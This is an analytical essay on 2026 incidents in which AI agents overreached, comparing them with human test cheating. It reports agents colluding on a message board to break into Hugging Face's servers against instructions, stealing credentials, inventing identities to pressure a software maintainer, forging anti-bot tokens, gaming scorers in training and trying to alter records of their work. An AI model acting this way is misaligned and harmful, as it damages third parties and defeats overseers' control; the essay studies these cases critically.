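Wijk and colleagues found that agents often knew they were exceeding their task, although Fortune had earlier concluded that the AI didn't know it was hacking. One agent noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

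A few agents did show restraint. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another had stolen credentials that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but it declined to do so on ethical grounds and kept investigating. A third asked on the message board whether it could send a researcher a polite email requesting data, and it obeyed when a fourth vetoed this as social engineering. The veto was odd, given that the agents were in the middle of a break-in. They had something like scruples, but these rarely limited what they did.

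The agents' loyalty to each other is harder to match with ordinary human conduct. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results might help the rest. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". The investigators saw no agents trying to free-ride on the others' work, as an agent that cared only about its own score would do in economists' simplest models.

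However, many of the volunteers gave up less than it seems, because they had little working time left or thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway. The agent that first proposed one of the risky experiments acted much like a person when it prepared to run the experiment, decided the risk to its own task was too high, and deleted its preparations minutes before submitting.

### Where the dispositions came from

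OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that it had rewarded much of this behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent found a way to read the hidden original, copied it and earned the reward. In another, an agent had to give a post on a practice website a particular time, but the site had no function for this. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time directly, which OpenAI's scoring also rewarded. Attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model.

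The loyalty seems to have a similar origin. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams through an official tool, and it thinks they generalised this teamwork to agents they had never been asked to work with. In rare cases during training, agents had already used improvised channels, and the scoring had reinforced this.

OpenAI found most of this only once it knew what to look for. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May. On 27 June, responders traced a monitoring alert to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board, but the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. Similarly, some managers at Wells Fargo knew about the gaming years before the bank ended it.

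The disposition also depended heavily on the setting. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. A bank's staff handbook is unlikely to have such a large effect on its employees. But METR's tests of o3 showed that instructions can't be relied on to suppress every such disposition.

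According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR has argued that a full investigation of such an incident should establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Both questions were outside the scope of the independent investigation and remain open, though OpenAI has partly answered the first about its own training.

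### Fake supporters and a zoo entrance

From 25 to 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested agents on two hacking challenges. It gave them access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that in 10 of 122 attempts, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

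*AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that AI agents tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. According to the institute's technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the attempts failed and the institute knows of no real harm.

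The agents were trying to complete the challenge, but it is less clear whether they meant to deceive a real person. AISI wrote only of "potentially deceptive behaviours", as quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. An agent in a hacking exercise might assume that everyone it meets is part of the exercise. The law firm Pinsent Masons also points out that AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. The case against the agents that attacked Hugging Face is stronger, because they were told to use only one method and wrote that they were breaking that instruction.

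A more mundane case came to light in October. Swarmchasers, an informal group of researchers, found agents on Tencent's cloud that were trying to answer questions such as which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. The answer was on Amap, an Alibaba-owned map service that blocks automated visitors. TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* describes how the agents went through other companies' web tools, tried to forge the tokens that Amap uses to recognise genuine visitors, and used access keys that other people had left in public code. Most of these attempts failed, but one key returned real data.

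The Indian Express' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* reports that Tencent said it had been using the agents to evaluate other companies' models and had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination. The researchers contacted the agents while they were running and invited a New York Times reporter to question them. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* reports that the agents said they were trying to answer users' questions as accurately as possible. Their explanation is plausible, but it is weak evidence because models' explanations don't always include what influenced them, and these agents showed signs of knowing they were being watched.

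The model put unusual effort into an ordinary goal. A human assistant who couldn't find out which gate was busiest would have rung the zoo or given up, because the answer isn't worth another hour of a person's time. Continued effort has very little downside for a model unless its developer adds one. OpenAI similarly found that its own agents rarely gave up on a task. The harder the task and the longer they worked on it, the more likely they were to join the message board and the attack.

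### What the cases can't tell us

These are only the cases that somebody noticed and published, so they are weak evidence of how often agents overreach. Swarmchasers recorded 2,818 attempts to get data from Amap, but nobody outside Tencent knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. Volunteers keep finding new examples. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes their search, which followed a Reuters report that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. If more people search, the number of known incidents will rise even when agents behave no worse.

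AISI's figure of 10 in 122, or about 8%, is a rate for two hacking challenges with some safeguards off. Agents in such tests are told to break into things, so it is less surprising when one breaks into the wrong thing than it would be if an accounting program did. The 90% who joined the attack on Hugging Face aren't typical either, because they were already on a message board devoted largely to cheating, which only a small share of the agents OpenAI launched ever used.

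The zoo case matters because the task had nothing to do with hacking. That was also true of some of OpenAI's earlier cases. In May, one agent tried to break out of its environment because it needed some linked files to fill in a spreadsheet.

### People who gamed a measure

The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt studied cheating by teachers in Chicago's elementary schools in *Rotten Apples* (2003). They looked for classes where scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and where many pupils gave the same unlikely series of answers. They estimated that a teacher or administrator cheated seriously, for example by changing pupils' answers, in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year. Cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. When the district later retested some of the suspect classes, most of their gains disappeared.

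Teachers have also cheated together. In 2011, Georgia state investigators concluded that 178 educators at 44 Atlanta schools had cheated on state tests, and 82 of them confessed. Some had gathered at a colleague's home to correct students' wrong answers. The investigators blamed unreasonable targets and a culture of fear.

| Case | Apparent aim | Scale | Whom they deceived or tried to | What stopped it |
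|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | To pass a test | About 700 agents over three days | Mostly automated scorers and security checks | Many runs ended, then Hugging Face cut off access |
| AISI's tests | To complete a hacking challenge | 10 of 122 attempts | A software maintainer | AISI noticed unusual data transfers |
| Tencent's cloud | To answer simple questions | 2,818 recorded attempts over 11 days | Amap's anti-bot system | Amap blocked most attempts |
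| Chicago schools | To raise test scores | At least 4–5% of classrooms a year | School officials and parents | Statistical checks, retests and discipline |
| Atlanta schools | To meet targets and keep jobs | 178 educators | School officials and parents | Journalists and state investigators |
| Wells Fargo | To meet sales goals and keep jobs | Thousands of staff over more than a decade | Customers and the bank | Journalists, lawsuits and fines |

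The aims in the second column are similar. In most of these cases, someone had also set a target that was very hard or impossible to reach honestly. The cases differ most clearly in speed, concealment and dissent.

The agents took under three days to go from their first message on the main board to running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, whereas auditors and journalists had years to catch Wells Fargo. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face shut the agents out.

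The teachers and clerks hid their conduct from people who could punish them. The agents mostly tried to fool programs, and the investigators found little sign that they were trying to hide from humans. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering the record of their work. But the agents wrote their plans openly in their reasoning, which made them easier to investigate than a bank clerk, though newer models may reveal less there.

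Some Wells Fargo employees reported the fraud, and several said the bank had fired them for it. Some teachers in Atlanta also came forward. In all their transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task, and another that it had no user to tell. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Wells Fargo had an ethics hotline and the agents had no obvious equivalent, though none of the agents that considered reporting looked for one.

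### What each position predicted

Someone who sees AI as the old problem of delegation would have expected cheating to concentrate on the impossible tasks, as it did, and could have predicted that rewarding shortcuts in training would produce more of them. But Hanson's argument is about what a principal loses to its own agent, and much of the damage here fell on Hugging Face, which was not the agents' principal. The agents' willingness to sacrifice their own scores is also hard to explain with models of self-interested agents, although Hanson did list easy coordination among the things that make delegation harder.

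Those who stress that human values drift can point to how fast the agents developed their own customs. They set rules for who could order a halt or veto a plan. Two agents independently invented personal mailboxes. Nobody used the first, but other agents copied the second. By 13 July some agents were signing messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation. Many came to treat the board as an authority, and one concluded that it could use stolen credentials elsewhere because the board hadn't forbidden it. People in an isolated group can also lose sight of outside rules, but rarely in five days. This supports both Hanson's view that circumstances shape values and Aaronson's worry that AI will change them too fast for anyone to respond.

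The evidence for the view that AI systems have no motives is mixed. Some of it supports the view. OpenAI supplied the goal of passing the test, and customer instructions nearly eliminated the attacks in a later experiment, as one would expect if the model was continuing whatever scene it was in. New arrivals on the board also often took up a role in the group with little deliberation. However, the agents did not follow OpenAI's instructions, which allowed only one method. A readiness to get around barriers also appeared in spreadsheet tasks, hacking tests and questions about a zoo, and in models from at least two developers. This pattern is enough to count as a motive in the functional sense, even if it depends on the setting.

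Yudkowsky and Soares expected capable systems to know what people wanted and not to care, and the attack on Hugging Face is the best example so far. It also fits their argument about sweets, because persistence and teamwork had seemed useful in training and became dangerous when the agents found new options. The motives themselves fit less well. The agents wanted to pass, to see how the examiner worked and to help their colleagues, which supports Carlsmith's observation that models have mostly misbehaved for reasons people can follow. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that they predicted this sort of by-product, a drive to satisfy a scorer, even an imaginary one, and that it looks familiar only because people take tests too.
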